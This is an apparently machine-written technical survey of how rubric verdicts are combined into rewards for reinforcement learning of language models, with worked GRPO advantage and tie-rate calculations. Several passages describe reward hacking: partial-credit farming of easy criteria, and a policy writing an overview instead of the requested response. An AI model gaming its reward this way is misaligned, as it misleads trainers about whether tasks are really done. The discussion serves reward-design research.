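# Partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards in rubric-based reinforcement learning

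## How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks where no program can check the answer. Each training prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. The model writes a response, a judge decides which criteria it meets, and a formula turns those decisions into a single number, the reward. Training then makes responses with high rewards more likely. The formula can give credit for each criterion met, or only when the response meets all of them or enough of them. Researchers have trained models both ways and disagree about which is better.

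Reinforcement learning has worked best for language models in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run a set of tests. Most medical questions allow no such check. A good answer has to name the likely condition, say when to see a doctor, and leave out dangerous advice. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) proposes rubrics as a middle way between automatic checks and preference models. A preference model is a second network that learns from pairs of responses to predict which one people would choose. The paper argues that such models overfit to surface features like length and need many comparisons. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li et al., 2025), from Meta, addresses a similar problem in instruction following. A request with six or more instructions about tone, format and length is hard to verify as a whole, but each instruction can be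 checked separately.

### Rubrics, judges and policies

The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires a rubric's criteria to be in plain language, explicitly organised and independent of one another. It also requires that a judge can verify each criterion separately and get the same result again. A criterion is one requirement in the rubric. The smallest kind is a yes/no question, and a rubric made up of such questions is a checklist.

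He et al. show a checklist from a conversation about hiking trails in the Ozarks, along with an expert's verdicts on one response.

| | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommends five to eight hikes in the Ozarks | Met (eight) |
| 2 | Puts each trail name in a bold, italic and underlined header | Not met (bold only) |
| 3 | Follows each header with one to three brief paragraphs | Met (two) |
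| 4 | Orders the hikes from shortest to longest average time | Met |
| 5 | Gives the time at the end of each section | Met |
| 6 | Writes the time in hours and minutes | Met |
| 7 | Replaces two trails from the previous turn with different ones | Met |

Real rubrics do not always meet the survey's definition. For instance, criteria 5 and 6 overlap, so a response without hiking times would presumably fail both.

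Here a person gave the verdicts. Training produces far too many responses for people to read, so the judge is usually another language model. For criteria such as word limits, it can also be an ordinary program. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) uses programs to check length and format, and a language model to judge style and tone. He and colleagues give their judge the conversation, the response and the rubric, and it returns an answer to each question. Judges make mistakes. Measured against human labels, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model had an F1 score (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) of 0.515 before He and colleagues fine-tuned it as a judge, and 0.728 afterwards. All the formulas below use the judge's verdicts, including any errors.

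The model in training is called the policy.

### The three rules

Suppose a rubric has $n$ yes/no criteria. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the judge finds criterion $i$ met, and 0 otherwise. The fractional reward is the share of criteria met:

$$R_{\text{frac}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

If some criteria matter more than others, each gets a weight $w_i$, and the reward is the weighted share:

$$R_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

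The threshold reward is 1 if the share reaches a set level $\tau$, and 0 otherwise:

$$R_{\tau} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R_{\text{frac}} \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The all-or-nothing reward is the product of the verdicts, so that a single 0 makes the whole reward 0:

$$R_{\text{all}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

An all-or-nothing reward is the same as a threshold of 100%. When a rubric has only one criterion, all three rules give the same reward. Gunjal and colleagues point out that the familiar reward for a checkable answer is this single-criterion case.

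The hiking response meets six of the seven criteria. Under the fractional rule, it earns 6/7, or 0.857. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it earns 0 because of the headers. If the threshold is five of seven, it earns 1, the same as a response that meets all seven. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) explains that a pass/fail check has at most two reward levels, whereas a rubric with partial credit raises the reward when an answer goes from meeting none of three criteria to meeting one.

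Weights change how much reward the response loses for failing the headers criterion. Gunjal and colleagues give a criterion a weight of 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. If the headers are optional and everything else on the hiking rubric is essential, the response earns 6/6.3, or 0.952. If we swap the labels, so that the failed criterion is the only essential one, it still earns 1.8/2.8, or 0.643. Weights have no effect under the all-or-nothing rule, because the reward is just the product of the verdicts. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend treating weighting and aggregation as separate decisions, because weights rescale what each criterion contributes and aggregation determines how the contributions combine.

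Some criteria describe faults. Gunjal and colleagues reword these so that a response meets the criterion by avoiding the fault ("The response avoids misinformation") and give them a weight of 0.9. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps negative weights for faults, but its formula likewise adds the weight's absolute value when the response avoids the fault. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the standard formula subtracts the weight when the fault occurs, then clips the total to between 0 and 1. A response meets a presence-based criterion by including some content, such as the name of a test or a line of advice. The difference between including something and avoiding something matters for reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better.

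Many rewards can also be built by combining sums and products. A conjunctive group is a subset of criteria that earns credit only if the response meets all of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* multiplies the verdicts inside each group, gives the group the combined weight of its members, and adds up the groups. On the hiking rubric, we might group criteria 2 and 3 as layout, 4 to 6 as timing, and 1 and 7 as content. The response then loses all credit for layout, including the credit for its good paragraphs, and earns 5/7, or 0.714.

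A gate, or veto, is a requirement whose failure cancels credit earned on other criteria. If the headers were a gate on the whole hiking rubric, the response would earn 0. If the number of hikes were the gate instead, the response would keep its 6/7. Anyone who uses gates has to decide which criteria should be gates, and could start from labels like those in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which marks every criterion as essential or additional.

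Some rubric rewards don't use yes/no verdicts. Fan and colleagues study a continuous score, the judge's log-probability of answering "yes" minus its log-probability of answering "no". Gunjal and colleagues also try what they call implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. No explicit formula combines the criteria, so it is hard to say how much partial credit the judge is giving.

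### From rewards to training

The usual training algorithm in this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, the policy samples several responses, which form a group. *DeepSeekMath* uses 64 per prompt, Gunjal and colleagues 16, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* 8. Each response gets a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the result is the response's advantage:

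$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The algorithm assigns this same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. It then adjusts the policy to make tokens from responses with positive advantages more probable and tokens from responses with negative advantages less probable, while limiting how much any one update can change the policy.

A response's advantage therefore depends on how its reward compares with those of other responses to the same prompt. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also makes this point about GRPO. A reward of 0.857 reinforces a response if the group's mean reward is lower, and discourages it if the mean is higher. For the same reason, adding a constant to every reward in the group, or doubling all of them, does not change the advantages. So the two treatments of negative weights described above give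 identical advantages, except where clipping changes a reward.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the hiking prompt. Response A meets all seven criteria, B (the response with the wrong headers) meets six, C meets five and D meets two. The fractional rewards have a mean of 0.714 and a standard deviation of 0.267, so B's advantage is (0.857 − 0.714)/0.267, or about 0.53. The same calculation for each response under each rule gives the following advantages.

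| Response | Criteria met | Fractional reward | Advantage | Threshold reward (5 of 7) | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1.000 | +1.07 | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 6 | 0.857 | +0.53 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 5 | 0.714 | 0.00 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 2 | 0.286 | −1.60 | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |

The fractional and threshold rules both reinforce B, but the all-or-nothing rule discourages it as strongly as it discourages D, which got almost everything wrong. The threshold rule reinforces C as strongly as the perfect response, so only the fractional rule ranks all four responses.

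If a second response that meets six criteria replaces A, every reward under the all-or-nothing rule is 0. A group whose responses all have the same reward is called a tied group, or a zero-variance group. Every advantage in it is zero, so the prompt doesn't push the policy in any direction. The fractional rewards in this example still differ, but fractional rewards can also tie, because a rubric with $n$ equally weighted criteria has only $n + 1$ possible scores. Fan and colleagues report that counting yes/no verdicts produces many ties.

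### Two concerns that pull apart

GRPO learns from reward differences within a group of responses, and one concern is that all-or-nothing rewards can remove those differences. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, train a model at the investment firm Vanguard to rewrite search queries. They give an example of four rewrites of one query, none of which brings the answer document into the top three results. A reward based only on the top three gives every rewrite 0, while a graded reward scores one of them highest because it finds the document at rank seven. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) adopts the design principle that rewards should vary whenever responses differ in quality and should not collapse partial credit into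 a binary result.

The other concern is that a sum, unlike a strict rule, allows compensation, meaning that a response can make up for a missed criterion by meeting others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a medical example in which a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may carry the same weight as a reminder to drink water, though the reminder is far easier to produce. A policy might then learn to raise its reward by meeting easy criteria while missing the important ones, which is called partial-credit farming. Presence-based criteria seem especially easy to farm, since one extra sentence can be enough to meet one.

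These concerns conflict. When a rule gives more credit to incomplete responses, GRPO more often has reward differences to learn from, but a policy can also collect more reward without ever meeting the hard criterion.

*Rubrics to Tokens* criticizes all-or-nothing rewards for sparsity, which is another name for the first concern, and fractional rewards for ambiguity. A fractional reward is ambiguous because two responses can get the same score for meeting entirely different criteria. This can be a problem even without farming, because the score alone does not identify which part of a response earned the credit.

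### The reward and the metric

The three rules can compute rewards during training or serve as metrics for measuring the model afterwards. *Rubrics to Tokens* uses both the all-or-nothing score and the share of constraints met as rewards and as metrics, but the reward and the metric need not match. Gunjal and colleagues train one of their medical models on a weighted sum and test it on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They test their science models on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test scored only on accuracy.

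The choice of metric can reverse which of two models scores higher. A model that meets six of seven criteria on every prompt scores 86% by the share of criteria met, while one that meets all seven on half the prompts and three on the rest scores 71%. If only perfect responses count, the first model scores 0% and the second 50%. The AdvancedIF benchmark counts only perfect responses, which may have favored the all-or-nothing reward that He and colleagues report did best on it.

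The choice of criteria for the metric also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scores its medical models both on the kind of prompt-specific rubric they trained on and on physician-written criteria not used in training. With only the first score, a policy that exploited partial credit could have been mistaken for one that had improved.

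## Partial credit in the first checklist and rubric reports

Two reports from July 2025 helped make partial credit the usual choice. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), which trains models to follow instructions. Gunjal and colleagues introduced Rubrics as Rewards (RaR) for medical and science questions. Both methods average the scores for individual criteria. In September 2026, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* observed that most work on rubric rewards still used a weighted sum.

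### How RLCF writes a checklist

RLCF defines a response as acceptable if and only if the answer to every question on its checklist is yes. This standard is all-or-nothing, but the reward is an average.

The simplest way to get a checklist is to ask a language model to extract one from the instruction. The RLCF researchers worried that this would mostly repeat the instruction, so they also tried a "candidate-based" method. Four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, first write responses of varying quality. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then uses these responses to write a checklist of the ways they could fail, and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers preferred the candidate-based checklist 56% of the time and the extracted one 38% of the time. The largest difference was in atomicity, meaning each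 item covers a single requirement (90% against 68%). Atomicity matters for partial credit because an item that combines two requirements gives no credit for meeting only one.

In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, which the researchers took as a sign of reward hacking. They added one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. To meet it, a response must address the request directly, without off-topic material, and in a fitting tone. The score for this requirement is averaged with the others, so a response that fails it can still earn credit for the rest. The researchers used the candidate-based method to write checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and named the resulting dataset WildChecklists.

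### Scoring the items

The judge in RLCF is again Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Although the items are yes/no questions, the judge rates how well the response meets each one on a scale from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times per item, and the item's score is the mean of the ratings. RLCF therefore gives partial credit within a single item as well as across items. Under the judge's instructions, however, a response with a critical error relevant to the question should get 0.

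Language models are poor at some simple checks, such as counting letters. If a program can check an item exactly, a language model writes that program, which returns 0 or 100. RLCF then averages this number with the judge's score, so a response that fails the exact check can still earn up to half of the item's credit.

The response's overall score is the average of its item scores, weighted by importance. This is the formula for the weighted fractional reward, with scores from 0 to 100 in place of yes/no verdicts.

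One instruction in the dataset is to write a sentence with the word "dense". Its checklist covers whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). Suppose response A is a fluent sentence without the word. On the first item, the program gives it 0 and the judge gives it 20, for an average of 10. If it gets 95 on the second item, its overall score is (100 × 10 + 75 × 95)/175, or 46.4, leaving aside the universal requirement. Response B contains the word but is ungrammatical. With 95 on the first item and 20 on the second, it scores 62.9. Neither response is acceptable by RLCF's definition, but the weighted average ranks B above A.

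### From scores to preference pairs

RLCF uses direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than GRPO. DPO trains the policy on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". It makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, while a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

Before training starts, the policy writes two responses to each prompt. The judge and the programs score both, and the response with the higher overall score is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The researchers keep only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one criterion, because pairs of similar quality offer little to learn from. After this filtering, the size of the difference has no effect, so a pair scored 62.9 and 46.4 gets the same labels as a pair scored 95 and 5.

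A tied pair in RLCF never reaches training, so it doesn't take up a place in the batch as a tied GRPO group does. The researchers discard 60% of the pairs anyway and fill each batch of 1,024 with pairs that have a clear order. Discarding a pair still wastes the compute used to score its responses. Scoring took about 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, compared with roughly 3 hours for training a model.

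An all-or-nothing reward would have discarded many more pairs, because it can only rank a pair in which exactly one response is perfect. If each response has a 10% chance of being perfect, that is true of 18% of pairs. When the researchers kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest score differences, performance fell sharply on two benchmarks, and they concluded that some of the harder, closer pairs are worth keeping. This is only indirect evidence about all-or-nothing rewards, because the pairs they kept did not necessarily contain a perfect response.

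With yes/no verdicts, the average would keep every preference that the all-or-nothing rule provides. A response that meets every criterion has the highest possible average, so it beats any response that misses one. The average would also add preferences between responses that both fail. Some of these may be bad, and it is debatable whether B is better than A.

RLCF's ratings from 0 to 100 weaken this guarantee. The judge's instructions describe a rating of 75 as unconditionally acceptable. Yet a response rated 75 on each of five equally weighted items averages 75, less than the average of 80 for a response rated 100 on four items and 0 on the fifth. DPO would train the policy to prefer the response that fails an item completely.

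### Averaged scores and full compliance

The main RLCF experiment starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that had already been through instruction training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports three headline gains, all relative to this starting model:

- 5.4% in the hard satisfaction rate on FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints
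- 6.9% on InFoBench, which measures the share of requirements met
- 6.4% on Arena-Hard, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's

The InFoBench figure doesn't match the paper's own table, where the score rises from 78.1 to 84.1, a relative gain of 7.7%.

The FollowBench result is the most relevant to the choice between reward rules. FollowBench has five levels, each adding one constraint to the instruction. The soft satisfaction rate is the share of constraints met. The hard satisfaction rate, an all-or-nothing metric, is the share of responses that meet every constraint.

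| Level | Soft rate before | Soft rate after | Hard rate before | Hard rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| 2 | 84.0 | 88.8 | 80.6 | 85.2 |
| 3 | 83.0 | 83.8 | 72.3 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| 5 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 54.4 | 61.8 |
| Average | 82.6 | 84.4 | 71.4 | 75.3 |

Training on averaged scores raised full compliance more than it raised the average. At level 5, the soft rate (the average share of constraints met) rose by 2 points, while the hard rate (the share of responses that met every constraint) rose by 7.4. The trained model missed almost as many constraints as before, but the misses were concentrated in fewer responses. If the policy had learned to satisfy easy constraints and skip hard ones, the soft rate should have risen while the hard rate stayed flat.

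The results on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that programs can check, are less encouraging. Its prompt-level score is the percentage of responses that follow every instruction in the prompt. RLCF raised this score from 75.0 to 77.3 on the loose version, which tidies up the response before checking it, and from 72.5 to 72.6 on the strict version. The researchers say that slight differences on IFEval are probably noise.

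Other rewards in the same experiment did not raise full compliance as much. The researchers also had the 72-billion-parameter judge rate whole responses without a checklist, and tried two leading preference models. The average hard rate on FollowBench fell to 70.3 with the judge, and to 69.5 and 70.4 with the preference models. These runs also kept the 40% of pairs with the largest differences, so filtering alone can't explain RLCF's gain.

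The quality of the checklists seems to matter a good deal. With checklists extracted directly from the instruction, the average hard rate reached only 72.8% and the soft rate did not improve. The starting model matters too. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training, RLCF raised the hard rate from 38.8% to 51.7%, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning on WildChat conversations reached 55.8%.

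The conference version of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* adds that RLCF improves Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct when they train on responses they did not generate themselves. All of these results come from training with DPO. The researchers left algorithms that learn directly from the size of the reward, such as GRPO, to future work.

### RaR and the weighted sum

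Gunjal and colleagues used partial credit in GRPO. They built two datasets of about 20,000 prompts each, one in medicine and one in science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both with access to reference answers. The rubrics contain 7.5 criteria on average, and each criterion belongs to one of four categories.

| Category | Description given to the rubric writer | Weight suggested to the writer | Weight in training | Share of medical criteria |
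|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | A critical fact or safety check, without which the response is invalid | 5 | 1.0 | 30.7% |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness or clarity | 3 to 4 | 0.7 | 34.1% |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 1 to 2 | 0.3 | 22.1% |
| Pitfall | A common mistake or omission | −1 or −2 | 0.9 | 13.1% |

The rubric writer gives every criterion a numerical weight and a category, but the training runs use only the category, which Gunjal and colleagues found easier to implement and interpret. As a result, a pitfall counts for almost as much as an essential criterion in training, but less than half as much in the writer's instructions.

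Gunjal and colleagues use the term "explicit aggregation" for the weighted share defined earlier. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, checks each criterion separately. Dividing by the rubric's total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

The verdict on each criterion is binary, but the reward is not, because it comes from a weighted sum of the verdicts. For example, a rubric with two essential, three important and two optional criteria and one pitfall is close to the average mix in the medical data. Its total weight is 5.6, and the weighted sum can take 42 different values, compared with two for an all-or-nothing reward.

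Under the same rubric, a response can make up for missing essential criteria by meeting the others. A response that misses both essential criteria and meets all the others earns 3.6/5.6, or 0.643. A response that meets both essential criteria and avoids the pitfall, but does nothing else, earns 2.9/5.6, or 0.518. The first response is invalid according to the instructions for writing rubrics, but it still gets the higher advantage if both appear in the same GRPO group.

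Gunjal and colleagues note that automatic checks can give a sparse signal, and they present rubric scores as a denser one. They also suggest that rubrics could act as a curriculum, since a model may meet only the simple criteria early in training and the harder ones later. An all-or-nothing reward would not work this way, because it gives no credit for meeting only some of the criteria. However, they left the curriculum idea for future work and did not test whether a policy that meets the easy criteria goes on to learn the hard ones.

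### Explicit against implicit aggregation

Gunjal and colleagues also tested an alternative, implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Its instructions are to score the response holistically, lower if it violates several criteria and higher if it satisfies them all, so this is partial credit too. The judge might fail a response for missing an essential criterion, but its instructions don't require that.

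Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method, using the same GRPO settings, judge and prompt-specific rubrics. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with a judge that rates responses from 1 to 10 without seeing a rubric, it improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% and GPQA-Diamond accuracy, averaged over ten runs, by about 7%, both in relative terms. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control and interpret but potentially brittle, and leave the choice to practitioners.

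Implicit aggregation appears to have only a small advantage over explicit aggregation. A third-party summary of the conference paper by Gunjal and colleagues, on the website Paper Notes, gives HealthBench scores of 31.2 for implicit and 29.7 for explicit aggregation, and GPQA-Diamond accuracies of 37.6% and 36.9%. These numbers may be unreliable, because the summary also gives a HealthBench score of 25.5 for rating without a rubric. Implicit aggregation's gain over that baseline would then be 22%, while the paper reports 31%.

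Even with exact numbers, we could learn little about partial credit itself from the comparison. The two methods differ in whether the judge considers the criteria separately or together, who sets the weights, and how many reward levels are possible, and any of these differences could explain the result. Later researchers have used implicit aggregation as a control when training models on medical tasks, to help separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of adding them up.

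The criteria seem to matter at least as much as the method of combining them. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model with explicit aggregation on four generic criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors, with equal weights for every prompt. It did worse than the models trained with prompt-specific rubrics. In a separate experiment on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, all the rubric runs used implicit aggregation. The model scored 32.0% when the rubric writer had no reference answer and 35.9% when it had one. It scored 34.8% with rubrics written by physicians and 23.9% with ratings that used neither a rubric nor a reference answer.

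HealthBench is also a partial-credit metric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* explains that it adds up the points for the criteria a response meets, subtracts points for faults, and divides by the total of the positive points. A model can therefore raise its HealthBench score without producing any more answers that meet every criterion. GPQA-Diamond can't show whether a model meets every criterion in a rubric more often, because a multiple-choice question has only one criterion. RaR thus has no result comparable to RLCF's on FollowBench.

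### The missing all-or-nothing run

Neither report trains a model with an all-or-nothing reward. The RLCF experiments vary the source of the scores, how the checklists are written, the number of ratings per item and the filter for response pairs, but always use a weighted average of the item scores. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge exploring only two aggregation strategies. They expected clear, separate criteria to be harder to exploit than a preference model's scores, but they ran no controlled tests of reward hacking.

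Gunjal and colleagues could have tested an all-or-nothing reward in RaR without a new judging method. Explicit aggregation already collects a yes/no verdict on every criterion, so they could have multiplied the verdicts instead of adding them. RLCF would also have needed a cutoff to convert its judge's numerical ratings, such as 75, into yes/no verdicts.

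## Theory: tied groups and the supply of learning signal

The RLCF and RaR experiments don't show how much learning signal would have been lost with an all-or-nothing reward, but simple probability gives a rough estimate. GRPO gets no learning signal from a tied group, in which every response has the same reward. How often groups tie depends on the reward rule, the length of the rubric and how good the policy already is.

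### Why a tied group produces no gradient

GRPO updates the policy along a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves the training objective fastest. At the start of an update, a group of $G$ responses contributes

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \left( \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}) \right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is response $i$, and $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens. The part in brackets is the change that would make response $i$ more probable. The advantage $A_i$ sets the sign and size of that change.

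Suppose every response has the same reward $r$. The group's mean is also $r$, so the difference between each reward and the mean is 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, which makes the advantage 0/0. Training code either adds a tiny constant to the denominator or sets the advantage to 0, as Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) do in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. Both fixes give $A_i = 0$, so every term in the sum is 0, whether all the responses were perfect or all of them were useless.

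Many GRPO runs also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. This penalty doesn't depend on the rewards, so it still acts on a tied group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes that the penalty then dominates the update, so training on the prompt pulls the policy back toward the reference model. Without a KL penalty, a tied group has no effect.

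A tied group still takes up a place in the batch. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes the batch's average gradient smaller and more sensitive to noise. If half the groups in a batch of 512 prompts tie, only 256 prompts provide any reward signal, though the policy generates responses to all 512.

### How often groups tie

Suppose a response meets each of $n$ criteria with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that it meets all of them is

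$$q = p^n$$

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a group ties if all $G$ responses are perfect, which has probability $q^G$, or if none is, which has probability $(1-q)^G$. The probability of a tie is therefore

$$P(\text{tie}) = q^G + (1-q)^G$$

For groups of eight, this gives the following results. The last column is the probability that all eight responses tie under an unweighted fractional reward, meaning that they all meet the same number of criteria.

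| Chance of meeting each criterion | Criteria | Chance that a response is perfect | Ties, all-or-nothing | Ties, fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 48% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 8% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12% | 35% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0.08% | 99% | under 0.1% |

An all-or-nothing reward loses almost no learning signal when the rubric is short and the policy is already good. With 20 criteria and a weaker policy, hardly any group provides a signal. Larger groups help between these extremes. With seven criteria and $p = 0.7$, sampling 64 responses instead of eight reduces the share of tied groups from 50% to 0.4%. With 20 criteria and the same $p$, it only reduces the share from 99% to 95%.

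Lowering the threshold can also reduce ties. With seven criteria and $p = 0.7$, a response has a 65% chance of meeting at least five, so requiring five instead of all seven cuts the share of tied groups from 50% to 3%. As the policy improves, however, the lower threshold starts to produce ties in which every response passes.

| Chance of meeting each of 7 criteria | Ties, all-or-nothing | Ties, threshold of 5 in 7 | Ties, fractional |
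|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 81% | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 57% | nearly 100% | 57% |

At $p = 0.9$, almost every response passes the threshold, and the policy gets no credit for fixing its remaining mistakes. A fixed threshold therefore suits only one stage of training. At $p = 0.99$, the all-or-nothing and fractional rules produce tied groups equally often, because nearly all the tied groups consist of perfect responses. These ties matter less, since the policy already satisfies the rubric on those prompts.

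### Correlated and uneven criteria

Real criteria are not independent, as the two overlapping criteria about hiking times showed. Positive correlation between criteria narrows the gap between how often groups tie under the two rules. In the extreme case, a response meets either all the criteria or none of them. Every response then scores 0 or 1 under both rules, so ties are equally common under each. The chance of a perfect response is $p$ instead of $p^n$. For a group of eight and $p = 0.7$, this lowers the share of ties under the all-or-nothing rule from 50% to 6%. For $p = 0.9$, it raises the share from 1% to 43%, because all eight responses are often perfect.

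Criteria also differ in difficulty. Suppose a response has an 80% chance of meeting each of six criteria but only a 10% chance of meeting the seventh. The average is still 70%, but the share of groups tied under all-or-nothing rewards rises from 50% to 81%. Ties remain rare under fractional rewards, but most of the signal comes from the easy criteria, which account for about 91% of the variance in the number of criteria met.

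Finally, prompts differ in difficulty. The tie formula is convex in $q$ (its graph curves upward), so groups tie more often when $q$ varies across prompts than they would if every prompt had the average $q$. For example, 51% of groups tie if 8% of the responses to every prompt are perfect, but 62% tie if 16% of the responses to half the prompts are perfect and none of the responses to the other half are.

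### Measured ties

*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured ties in a GRPO run on mathematics problems, with eight responses per group and a single pass/fail verdict for each response. Over 16,882 logged steps, 58.8% of groups tied, and the share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run. In a rubric experiment covered later in this report, about two-thirds of groups tied under a single pass/fail verdict.

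Under fractional scores, pairs of responses can tie often even when whole groups rarely do. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that about 6% of response pairs have equal rubric points in one setting and 21% in another. For seven criteria and $p = 0.7$, the independence model predicts that 23% of pairs tie, but that only about one in 8,000 groups of eight ties completely.

Graded scores can still tie often if the judge gives one overall score instead of a verdict on each criterion. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that alternated between answering prompts and writing rubrics, and a judge scored each answer as a whole under its rubric. At five checkpoints, between 27% and 44% of groups had exactly equal scores. Badly written rubrics can't fully explain this, since 27% of groups tied at the checkpoint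 where 99% of the rubrics were in a valid format. The authors suggest checking whether the tied answers are nearly identical. They drop the group if so, and otherwise use it to train the model to write rubrics that can tell the answers apart.

*ARBOR* (2026) provides direct evidence that rubric scores can break ties. It adds rubric scores to the final-answer reward for search agents, which are models that look up information over several steps. The added scores created reward differences in 32–42% of the groups that had tied on the final answer alone. Ties fell by 54–61% where every answer was wrong and by 18–31% where every answer was right.

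### Counting reward levels

Bhattarai and colleagues make the case for partial credit by counting the rewards that a response can get. If criterion $j$ has $|Z_j|$ possible scores, a weighted sum can take up to

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} |Z_j|$$

different values, provided that no two combinations of scores add up to the same total. A pass/fail check has at most two. Seven yes/no criteria allow up to 128 levels, and seven criteria with three possible scores each allow up to 2,187. With equal weights, many combinations coincide, and seven yes/no criteria give only eight levels. Bhattarai and colleagues argue that the intermediate levels matter most early in training, when nearly every response is imperfect and the policy needs to know which are less bad.

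This count overstates the benefit, because a group of eight responses can show at most eight reward levels, however many the rubric allows, and needs only two to avoid a tie. Bhattarai and colleagues compare their trained model with its starting points, not with a model trained on a pass/fail version of the same rubrics, so they don't measure what the extra levels contribute.

### What the standard deviation cancels

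It is tempting to think that a fractional reward also gives a gentler signal, with small differences in quality producing small updates. In standard GRPO, this is false. Suppose the rewards in a group take only two values, with $k$ responses at the higher one and the rest at the lower one. Subtracting the lower value from every reward and dividing by the gap between the two values turns the rewards into 0s and 1s. Neither operation changes the advantages, so they depend only on $k$ and $G$:

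$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

If one response in a group of eight scores higher than the other seven, and those seven tie, its normalized advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, whatever the size of the gap. The table compares four such groups on a seven-criterion rubric.

| Criteria met by the best response | Criteria met by each of the other seven | Fractional advantages | All-or-nothing advantages |
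|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +2.65 and −0.38 |
| 7 | 0 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +2.65 and −0.38 |
| 6 | 5 | +2.65 and −0.38 | all 0 |
| 1 | 0 | +2.65 and −0.38 | all 0 |

In the first two rows, the two rules give identical advantages. In the last two, only the fractional rule gives any signal, and that signal is strong. A response that meets one criterion when the other seven meet none gets the same advantage as a perfect response among seven failures. When a group has only two reward levels, the size of the gap between them cancels, so the rules differ only in which responses they distinguish. With three or more levels, their relative spacing matters, but their overall scale still cancels. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) likewise concludes that dividing a rubric score by its total weight, as RaR does, has no effect on advantages normalized within the group.

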